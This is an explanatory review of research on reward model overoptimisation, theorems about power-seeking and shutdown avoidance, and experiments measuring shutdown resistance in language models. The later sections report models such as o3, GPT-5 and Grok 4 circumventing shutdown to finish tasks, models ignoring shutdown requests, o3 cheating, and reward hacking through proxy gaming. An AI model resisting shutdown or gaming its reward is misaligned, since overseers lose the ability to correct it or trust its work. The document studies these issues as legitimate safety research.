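The best-known measurements are from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and test smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against these proxies.

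One method was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the true reward followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. A larger β makes the true reward peak earlier and fall faster. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

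Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, not by deriving them from a theory. Their one real forecast came from the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data with n up to 1,000 and then found also worked up to 60,000. Neither formula can hold indefinitely, because both eventually predict an unlimited loss, and a model with finitely many possible responses can't do worse than its worst response.

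Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline in true reward. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The true reward at a given divergence was the same with or without a KL penalty, so adding the penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

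A simple calculation explains the initial rise. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of n scores is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1. The proxy reward should therefore grow roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence.

Random errors alone don't explain the later fall. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. A response that scores one point higher then has an expected true reward that is higher by

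variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

This fraction is always positive, so selecting for higher proxy scores should always help, though by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to the model moving away from the kind of responses the reward model was trained on, though their experiments don't isolate this cause. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data, but extremely long ones may not be.

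### DPO and trained judges

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it produces similar curves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used three loss functions and seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

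As the KL divergence increased, win rates generally rose and then fell. With weak penalties, models often did best after seeing only 25% of the data. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with the IPO loss.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so a good fit is weak evidence about the mechanism. The mechanism probably differs from the one in reinforcement learning, because DPO's loss barely constrains responses outside the dataset. In a toy problem with one comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that a small network shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data under each of the three losses.

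In a newer experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories. Language models acted as judges during training, choosing between pairs of new stories, and a larger judge with 32 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. The experiment used Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons.

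One of the smaller judges reasoned before giving its verdict. Training had raised its agreement with the large judge from 60.0% to 83.2% on a fixed set of human-written stories. The large judge's rating of the story-writing model trained with this small judge reached 803, then fell to 501. With the untrained version of the small judge, the final rating was 542.

Judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate on the fixed set, but led to a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. They were also trained differently, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning caused the difference. The results fit the covariance formula, in which a judge's accuracy matters only on the responses that the model currently gives, and a test on human-written stories may not measure that.

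The true reward can also stay flat instead of falling. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model learned to produce more citations and legal jargon, which raised its proxy reward from −0.5 to 1.7. The true reward and its correlation with the proxy reward both stayed near zero throughout training.

### How much optimisation the data can support

More comparisons should make a reward model safer to optimise, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model of selection. The true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If the KL divergence can be at most K, then

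true gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

One part of the proof limits how much any policy can gain by moving a distance K from the reference policy. For normally distributed rewards, the limit is σ√(2K), however good the data are. The other part counts the responses covered by M comparisons, which number at most 2M, with about 2pM relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the rest. On average, the best of N normally distributed rewards is at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

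The researchers also show that a developer can reach this limit, up to a constant factor, by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses, ranking them, and choosing the best relevant one.

The formula implies that data has steeply diminishing returns. If p were 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one allows changes that the data can't inform.

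To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The difference between √(ln M) and ln M was too small to distinguish them in statistical tests. For the larger proxies trained on noise-free labels, √(ln M) did better in the tests. Results were similar with exponential tilting instead of best-of-n.

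The formula's success doesn't confirm the mechanism in the proof. In the theoretical model, the developer can gain only by choosing responses that appeared in the comparisons. All test prompts and responses in the experiment were new, so a table of the compared responses would have given no gain. The networks succeeded by generalising, which the theory summarises in a single number, p.

The theory also doesn't explain why the true reward falls. Its ideal proxy scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. Under that proxy, every policy's expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward, so a larger budget can't lower the expected true reward, and the theory predicts a plateau. The main test also used only the peak of each curve, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work. Best-of-n and tilting reweight a fixed set of responses from the reference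 policy, whereas reinforcement learning changes the network that produces them.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a related model of selection to prove that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an extremely large amount of information about the true reward. If the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited, however, maximising even a proxy with little of this information can improve on current performance.

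### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty is supposed to keep a model close to responses that the reward model scores reliably. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function as x grows.

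Suppose the probability that a response scores above t is 1/t³ for large t. A model could give responses scoring above 1,000 just 1% of the time and otherwise behave normally. Its average proxy reward would rise by at least 10 points, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.15. If it instead gave responses scoring above a million 0.001% of the time, its average would rise by at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.0003. If these scores come from errors, the true reward barely changes. With a normal distribution, extreme scores are so rare that the same gain requires a larger KL divergence as t increases.

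The paper also proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward of the best policy grow without limit. This can fail without independence. In one of the paper's examples, errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward, but only mediocre responses have errors. Selecting for higher and higher scores then mostly finds mediocre responses with large errors.

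A language model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but they could still behave as if they were over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues tested for this in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-generated sequences. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous.

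They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found scored only 1.9 points above the average, and its probability under the reference model was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 but produce a KL divergence of 13.4, which is far too much for such a small gain.

The catastrophic case therefore did not appear in these reward models, but this doesn't test the theorem, which predicts it only for heavy-tailed errors. A stronger search might also find worse sequences. Since the errors seem to be light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues suggest that the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments happened because errors were not independent of true quality. Responses with very high scores may have features that raise the reward model's score but that people dislike.

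### Geometry or selection

Nobody appears to have published a test of the angle or the stopping rule on a large language model. Estimating occupancies isn't the main obstacle, since *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) estimates them from sampled behaviour in small environments, and elsewhere trains a second network to estimate how much two policies' occupancies differ.

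A bigger problem is that the angle gives every possible response equal weight. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so the angle would mostly measure whether the proxy and the true reward score gibberish similarly. The idealised path has a similar flaw, since it can raise the probabilities of two equally rewarded responses by the same amount even if one is far less likely than the other. Tilting instead multiplies existing probabilities, so very unlikely responses gain almost nothing at first.

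Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy using a correlation that avoids the problem with gibberish. This correlation is also the cosine of an angle between two rewards, but it weights each state and action by how often the base policy visits it. Their penalty for moving away from the base policy, which they tested in RLHF, is the closest anyone has come to applying the geometric idea to a language model, although their method doesn't follow the path through the polytope.

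For a single prompt, the polytope is a simplex whatever the prompt or reward model, so its shape can't explain why larger reward models lead to later peaks and smaller declines. The explanation has to come from the rewards and from which responses the language model is likely to give. The shape matters more for agents that act over many steps, because an action in one state affects which states they can reach later.

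Selection under independent, normally distributed noise explains the initial rise and the diminishing returns, but it can't produce a fall. The full curve most plausibly comes from selection with errors concentrated among the highest-scoring responses. Optimisation at first mostly removes responses that are bad under both rewards, then increasingly favours responses that the proxy overrates.

The evidence for this geometric explanation is mostly indirect. A direct test would repeatedly sample a model's responses during training, have people rate them, and check whether the true reward starts to fall when the covariance between those ratings and the proxy scores reaches zero. The explanation has held in small tabular problems, but no one has tested it this way in language models, although the curve it describes is common in them.

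## The power-seeking theorems and the dispute over whether they cover trained agents

The power-seeking theorems concern incentives that most rewards, good or bad, might create, whereas reward hacking and Goodhart's law concern rewards that differ from what the designer wants. An agent can rarely achieve its goal once someone switches it off, so agents with many different goals may have a reason to avoid shutdown. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals would find the same intermediate steps useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set out an influential version in 2012, also expected capable agents to preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources.

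Turner and colleagues proved a version of the power-seeking thesis for optimal policies in finite MDPs. Later papers tried to extend the result to trained agents. Philosophers have questioned how much any of these theorems show, and Turner is now one of the strongest critics of applying the original theorem to real systems.

### Power as average success

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down and stays in that state forever. If it goes right, it enters a hallway, from which it can go to one of three rooms and stay there. The reward at each step depends only on where the agent is.

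Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where the average is over a range of possible reward functions. V*(s) is the highest expected return the agent can get from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns what is left into an average per step.

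If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hallway has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, so going right leads to more POWER.

The result depends on which rewards are averaged. If we knew that shutdown earned 1 and everything else earned 0, shutdown would have a POWER of 1 and the hallway 0. POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any reward. In one of the paper's examples, a state leads to two extra outcomes, but only through two of an astronomically large number of actions. An agent that would never find those actions has more practical control in another state with fewer outcomes.

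The action that leads to more POWER is also not always the better choice. In another example, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal for only a third of random rewards, while the other leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal for the rest. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a separate argument about which actions are optimal.

### Counting permutations

If the agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future, its choice at the fork depends only on the rewards of the states where it can end up. If those rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4.

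The main theorem applies to any reward function, without assuming that rewards are random. It covers every way of reassigning the function's values to different states, a set called the orbit. If the four end states have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1, there are 24 assignments. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and one of the three rooms gets it in the other 18.

The proof pairs each reward assignment that favours shutdown with one that favours staying on. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with the first room's makes that room best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour staying on as favour shutdown. In this example, the same swap also works with the second and third rooms, so the ratio is three to one.

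More generally, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many permutations of any reward favour the larger set. So policies with the highest average reward tend not to end up in any given state where they could stay forever. This applies to the first room at the fork as well as to shutdown, since 18 of the 24 assignments make some other end state best. Shutdown is special only because the agent can't pass through it on the way to somewhere else. A robot that would get more reward elsewhere therefore has to avoid shutdown altogether, although it can still cross a room where it wouldn't stay.

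Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where dying immediately leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of other states reachable. Most permutations of any reward therefore favour avoiding immediate death, even when the reward is unrelated to the game's usual score.

### Why "most" is not a forecast

The theorem gives every permutation equal weight, but designers choose rewards deliberately. A designer who wants the agent to shut down can assign the 10 to shutdown, even though 18 of the 24 permutations favour staying on. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations are more likely in practice than others, but add that designers may find it hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

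Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality and makes it one of five challenges to the theorems. Suppose a person can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the true moral values among these four actions would favour harming her, but this is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her.

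The reward hacking cases support the claim that good rewards are hard to write. But the mistakes in those cases were specific oversights, such as forgetting to count the car stopped on the ramp, and the permutation argument doesn't show that oversights usually favour the agent staying switched on.

Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on what one treats as a separate state. One could replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. With ten such states behind the left-hand door and three rooms behind the right, random rewards would favour Dreamland with probability 10/13, or 77%.

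If agents would choose Dreamland, designers could use it to make them harmless, so the threat would not be very durable. If a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland as much the same as shutdown, counting states is the wrong way to predict its behaviour. A defender could accept the first conclusion and point out that nobody wants to build an agent that spends its time in Dreamland. The second conclusion is harder to answer, because the real world has no natural division into states that deserve equal weight.

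### What random goals imply

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow similarly uses decision theory to ask which choices become more likely if an agent's desires are random. Suppose going right at the fork took the agent to one of the three rooms at random. The agent would have to compare shutdown's reward with the average of the three rooms' rewards. If rewards are equally likely to fall above or below their mean by any given amount, shutdown and staying on would each be better half the time. Staying on has a 3/4 chance of being best only if the agent can choose its room afterwards.

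Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave more choices for later, which agrees with the fork. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's current desires and towards leaving less to chance. The last arises because averaging over many outcomes pulls an option's value towards the middle, and an option with a middling value is rarely the best of several. This bias can count against a bid for power with an uncertain result.

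Gallow finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that results about agents with random desires at best weakly support Bostrom's fears. Critics reply that Gallow's models contain no actions resembling those items, so the analysis could not have found such a bias.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a version of the thesis that makes fewer assumptions about the environment. In this version, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if the first offers everything the second does and something new. If the first option expands the range in every direction, as a large sum of money might, any agent that cares which outcome occurs will prefer it.

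Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent choose one outcome to rule out, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it choose one outcome to raise to probability 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the highest expected value two kinds of agent can get from each option.

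| Agent's values for the four outcomes | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent prefers protection against the one bad outcome if it is easy to please, and a better chance of the one good outcome if it is hard to please. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals therefore can't tell which option it will prefer.

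Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be of limited use for prediction in a world where many agents limit each other's power. The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal would give an agent reason to seek such power, unless it already expected to do very well without it or stood to lose a lot by trying. But Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random.

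### Agents that don't maximise reward

Trained networks are often far from optimal, so the original theorem does not cover them. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making process is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For a training process, the settings might be the reward function.

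Suppose that each setting that leads to shutdown can be permuted into n settings that lead to some other outcome, and that no two of the settings produced this way are the same. Then each orbit contains at least n times as many settings that lead away from shutdown as settings that lead to it. In the fork, n is 3.

The agent doesn't need to be good at getting reward. An agent that always chooses the end state with the lowest reward would choose shutdown in only six of the 24 assignments. One that picks an end state at random would stay on three quarters of the time. An agent that shuts down regardless of its reward is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

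These examples show how weak this notion of power-seeking is. The agent that picks at random usually stays on, but only because most of its options involve staying on, and it would give up nothing to keep those options.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge by working out what different decision-makers would do, without training any agents. They expect more powerful training methods to be more retargetable. If a method never gets an agent out of the first room, changing the rewards in later rooms will make little difference. The reward has much more influence over where the agent ends up when the method can teach it to reach any room.

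The KL penalty in RLHF can also prevent retargeting. Suppose the reference policy shuts down 97% of the time and goes to each of three rooms 1% of the time, and the designer gives one of these four end states a reward of 1 and the others 0. If the penalty's coefficient, β, is 0.5, the optimal policy's odds of reaching the rewarded state are about 7 times the reference policy's. A model rewarded for going to the first room would still shut down 91% of the time, so shutdown would be the most likely result whichever state was rewarded. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, and the model would go to the rewarded room more than 99% of the time. Whether the theorem covers a fine-tuned language model therefore depends partly on how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to the reference policy.

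### Whether a trained agent pursues reward

In a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", Turner questioned a more basic assumption of the first paper. Policy gradient methods use the reward to update a network's parameters. This strengthens whatever calculations led to the rewarded actions, but it doesn't necessarily make reward the network's goal. In CoinRun, for example, reaching the coin strengthened the habit of running to the right, and many agents later ran past the coin.

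Turner and Tadepalli warn in a footnote that they use the term "reward function" loosely when they discuss a trained agent's goals. Turner has also added warnings to posts about the theorems. In one, Turner describes the 2021 results as technically correct but irrelevant to alignment in practice, because trained policies aren't optimal and reward functions aren't goals. Turner considers the second paper less misleading because it covers learned policies.

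A policy can be optimal for a reward function that nothing inside the network represents, since a policy's return depends only on its behaviour. But the identifiability theorems show that almost any behaviour is optimal for some reward function, so finding one that fits afterwards explains little. The power-seeking theorems can predict what an agent will do in a new situation only if we have some idea in advance of which function will fit.

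### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to fill this gap. They assume that the agent learns some goal, which need not be the training reward, and that its behaviour in training was optimal for that goal. They represent the goal as a reward function and assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal for which that behaviour is optimal.

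The agent then enters a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Training provides no information about the rewards of the new states, so permuting those rewards produces another goal that fits the training data equally well. Krakovna and Kramar can therefore apply the retargetability result.

In their model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly. Suppose shutdown is optimal under some goal, but the agent can reach another state and return to it often enough that the expected number of visits, discounted by γ per step, is greater than 1. Swapping that state's reward with shutdown's then makes shutdown no longer optimal. If n states meet this condition, avoiding shutdown is better under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals for which the two options aren't equally good.

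As γ rises, more states count. If the agent can remain in a state after reaching it, a γ of 0.5 includes only states one step away, a γ of 0.9 includes those up to 22 steps away, and a γ of 0.99 includes those up to 459.

The proof also requires that no reward is negative. If every step gave a reward of −1, as in the Mountain Car task, the best policy might be to shut down immediately.

The most doubtful assumption is that training is equally likely to produce any goal compatible with the rewards it gave. In the maze game, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. Most compatible goals would have sent the agent elsewhere in new mazes, because training did not restrict the rewards there, but the agents usually went to the top right. Turner argues that the assumption therefore predicts poorly even for simple networks.

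Krakovna replies that the theorem doesn't have to predict which goal an agent learns, because most goals compatible with its training favour avoiding shutdown. This reply holds only if the goals that networks learn are no more favourable to shutdown than a random selection of compatible goals would be. The maze agents show that networks carry features of their training into new situations, so a model that learned to accept shutdown requests during training may also accept them in new situations.

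### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Even an agent that avoids shutdown may not want to control anyone. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would therefore pursue power, and a much stronger one is that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

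The theorems support at most the first two claims, and only for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their model contains only one agent, so it can't show whether the agent's gain would be anyone else's loss. Tarsney gives an example where it wouldn't be. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggested, each of them has complete power over the order.

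An older theorem, from a 2015 model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, does deal with resources. The model's agent allocates them between regions of the universe. It will strip a region it doesn't care about whenever that helps it achieve more elsewhere, and it will strip a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Thorstad objects in the 2024 paper that the designers choose how much each region matters to the agent, and they would presumably give a high weight to the one where people live.

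Another of the five challenges is the "wise fool" problem. To be dangerous, an agent must be clever enough to overpower humanity, but the theorems represent it as a simple maximiser that doesn't consider whether it should do so. Thorstad argues that language models already understand human morality well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research.

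A model's ability to give the right answer is weak evidence about what it would do as an agent. In METR's tests, OpenAI's o3 cheated even though it could correctly say that cheating went against the user's intentions. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that agents will lack moral motivation, but giving the right answer doesn't show that a model has it.

Bostrom's argument relies on the idea that certain steps "promote" an agent's goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a different objection, that existing philosophical accounts of promotion don't support the argument's conclusions about danger. This objection matters less for the theorems, which compare expected returns and don't need a general account of promotion.

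### The case that longer tasks make the theorems more relevant

Defenders of the theorems can accept many of these objections about current systems and still expect the theorems to become more relevant. Tarsney notes that AI systems able to carry out complex plans on their own would be very valuable, so developers have a strong reason to build them. To succeed at long tasks, an agent must care about distant results and choose well among many possible plans. Turner and colleagues point out that the field is trying to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones.

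In the fork, with random rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that shutdown is optimal is 1/2 − γ/4, so it falls as the time horizon lengthens. An agent with γ near 0 compares shutdown only with the hallway, so each is best about half the time. Shutdown is optimal 27.5% of the time at γ = 0.9, and this approaches 25% as γ approaches 1.

The theorems about average reward assume an endless future, but reinforcement learning for language models usually divides work into episodes. Even with γ equal to 1, nothing that happens after an episode affects its reward. An agent that had learned to maximise this reward would therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown before it finished the task, but not afterwards.

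A model could also learn more directly to avoid shutdown through training on long tasks. If the model lost its reward when interrupted, training would strengthen whatever behaviour prevented interruptions. This would happen under the single reward function used in training, whether or not most others favoured staying on. Seeing such a model avoid shutdown would therefore not show that the mechanism in the theorems was responsible.

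### What the theorems would predict for language models

The theorems can't be applied directly to a language model that only writes text. In the token-level MDP, each token makes the text longer, so the model can never return to an earlier state while it is writing. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem requires a state that the agent can keep revisiting, so it makes no prediction here.

If each complete response is treated as an end state, the original theorem wrongly predicts that chatbots will tend to write responses of the maximum permitted length. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, more than 99.99% of possible responses are that long, so nearly all permutations of a typical reward would make one of them the best response. Real chatbots usually stop much sooner. The theorem is still true, but developers choose rewards that favour useful answers, and the reference policy makes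 most long strings of tokens extremely unlikely.

A fairer test would use language models as agents in an environment where their choices have lasting outcomes. Researchers could fine-tune many copies of one model with different rewards that all favour the same behaviour on the training tasks. They would then put each copy in a new situation where it can shut down or choose one of n other lasting outcomes. The instructions should not mention shutdown, and shutting down should not interrupt an assigned task.

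If the copies' goals in the new situation were like independent random draws, and each copy pursued its goal well over a long horizon, the results should match the table below. The last column covers a version of the test with ten harmless outcomes in place of shutdown, as in Dreamland.

| Other outcomes (n) | Copies that avoid shutdown | Copies that avoid the ten harmless outcomes |
|---|---|---|
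| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 75% | 23% |
| 9 | 90% | 47% |
| 99 | 99% | 91% |

If a copy that stayed on received one of the n outcomes at random, about half the copies should choose shutdown, whatever n is. If the n outcomes take several steps to reach, copies trained to value only immediate results should also avoid shutdown less often than copies trained on longer tasks.

These percentages describe differences between copies with different goals, so a single model that avoids shutdown in 75% of its attempts would not confirm them. Researchers have already reported shutdown avoidance in language models, but a high rate could also come from training to finish tasks or from unclear instructions. If the theorems' mechanism causes the avoidance, the rate should depend on how many outcomes the model can choose between. If the rate stayed the same as n rose from 1 to 99, that prediction would be wrong,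 even if the models often avoided shutdown.

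## Power-seeking and shutdown avoidance measured in language models

The most direct test of the power-seeking theorems would be to train copies of one language model with different rewards and count how many avoid shutdown. Nobody appears to have done this. Researchers have instead compared different models, stages of training and prompts. Many models avoid shutdown in some of these tests, at rates from under 1% to about 95%, but the results suggest several causes besides the one in the theorems.

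### Instrumental goals at different stages of training

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He et al., 2025) tests whether models trained with direct reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than models trained with RLHF. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks on six themes, including evading shutdown, self-replication and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another language model judges whether each response shows the behaviour. Models trained in these two ways usually also differ in size, data and developer, so a difference in scores isn't enough to conclude that the type of training caused it.

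Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided much of this problem by giving the same 76 tasks to 16 versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive stages of training. The table shows six of these versions.

| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental | Agreement between two judges |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 75% |
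| After DPO | 38.2% | 64% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 55% |
| RLVR, step 600 | 31.6% | 70% |
| RLVR, step 1,050 | 18.4% | 80% |
| End of RLVR | 11.8% | 88% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe the rate as rising early in RLVR and then falling, but most of the rise came with DPO, before RLVR began. Apart from a peak at step 200, the rate was between 34% and 41% in every version they tested up to step 450. The peak may be partly chance, since there were only 76 tasks, and the two judges agreed least at that step.

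The evidence for the fall is stronger. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of RLVR, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental responses and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The paper's abstract and main text give different p-values for the fall, but all are below 0.05. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

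If reinforcement learning generally made models seek power, OLMo-3 should have sought it more often as RLVR progressed. It didn't, but the theorems don't imply that it would. Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewards for correct answers in mathematics or coding give a model little incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown.

Preference training may have the opposite effect. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a finding by Perez and colleagues that models with more RLHF training more often said they preferred to avoid shutdown. OLMo-3's higher rate after DPO fits this pattern, but a change of that size would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

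InstrumentalEval measures only what models write, and some of its prompts invite the behaviour they are meant to test for. In one, the model is in charge of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and has to describe its plans, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that suggests something underhand may only be following the instructions in the prompt.

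### Shutdown in the middle of a task

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve, which the models fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and kept answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

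An instruction to allow shutdown lowered the rate of shutdown avoidance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that the Palisade researchers suggested reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding may be part of why models avoid shutdown. The OLMo-3 results are evidence against this as a general rule, though those models only described what they would do.

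Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed the simpler explanation that the models had conflicting instructions, because they couldn't finish the problems if they allowed the shutdown. The researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version of the test, and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure.

| Version of the test | Runs with immediate compliance |
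|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Clear priority for shutdown, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown request arrives after the task | 100% |

The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication in Palisade's environment. o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with the original prompts and in none with the clearer ones. Zero in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

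A model that valued its own survival should also resist shutdown after finishing its task, but Gemini did not. This result fits both the explanation based on conflicting instructions and a limited kind of instrumental reasoning, in which staying on matters only because the current task requires it.

One of the Palisade researchers later agreed that the behaviour came mostly from something like a drive to complete tasks, and said the team had never claimed to have found a survival drive. The researcher also noted that clearer instructions hadn't eliminated resistance in every model.

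Others argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is what instrumental convergence means. On this view, a clear instruction can outweigh that reasoning without removing it. The DeepMind researchers replied that the maths test provides little evidence that training has produced a general tendency to avoid shutdown regardless of the task. The distinction matters because developers can override a goal that comes from the prompt with another instruction, which might not work for a goal that the model carries from one task to the next.

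A model may also doubt that a shutdown request is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave models a tool to check whether a request carried a trusted operator's digital signature. They inserted shutdown requests at different points in recorded coding sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of sessions.

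In a smaller experiment without the signature check, models complied much less often. On one set of command-line tasks, the failure rate rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Some apparent resistance may therefore be caution about the sender, which can be useful. When the researchers hid shutdown requests in files that the models had to read, Fable 5 stopped for only 1 of 32. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 4.0% of the ordinary requests and stopped for 26 of the hidden ones.

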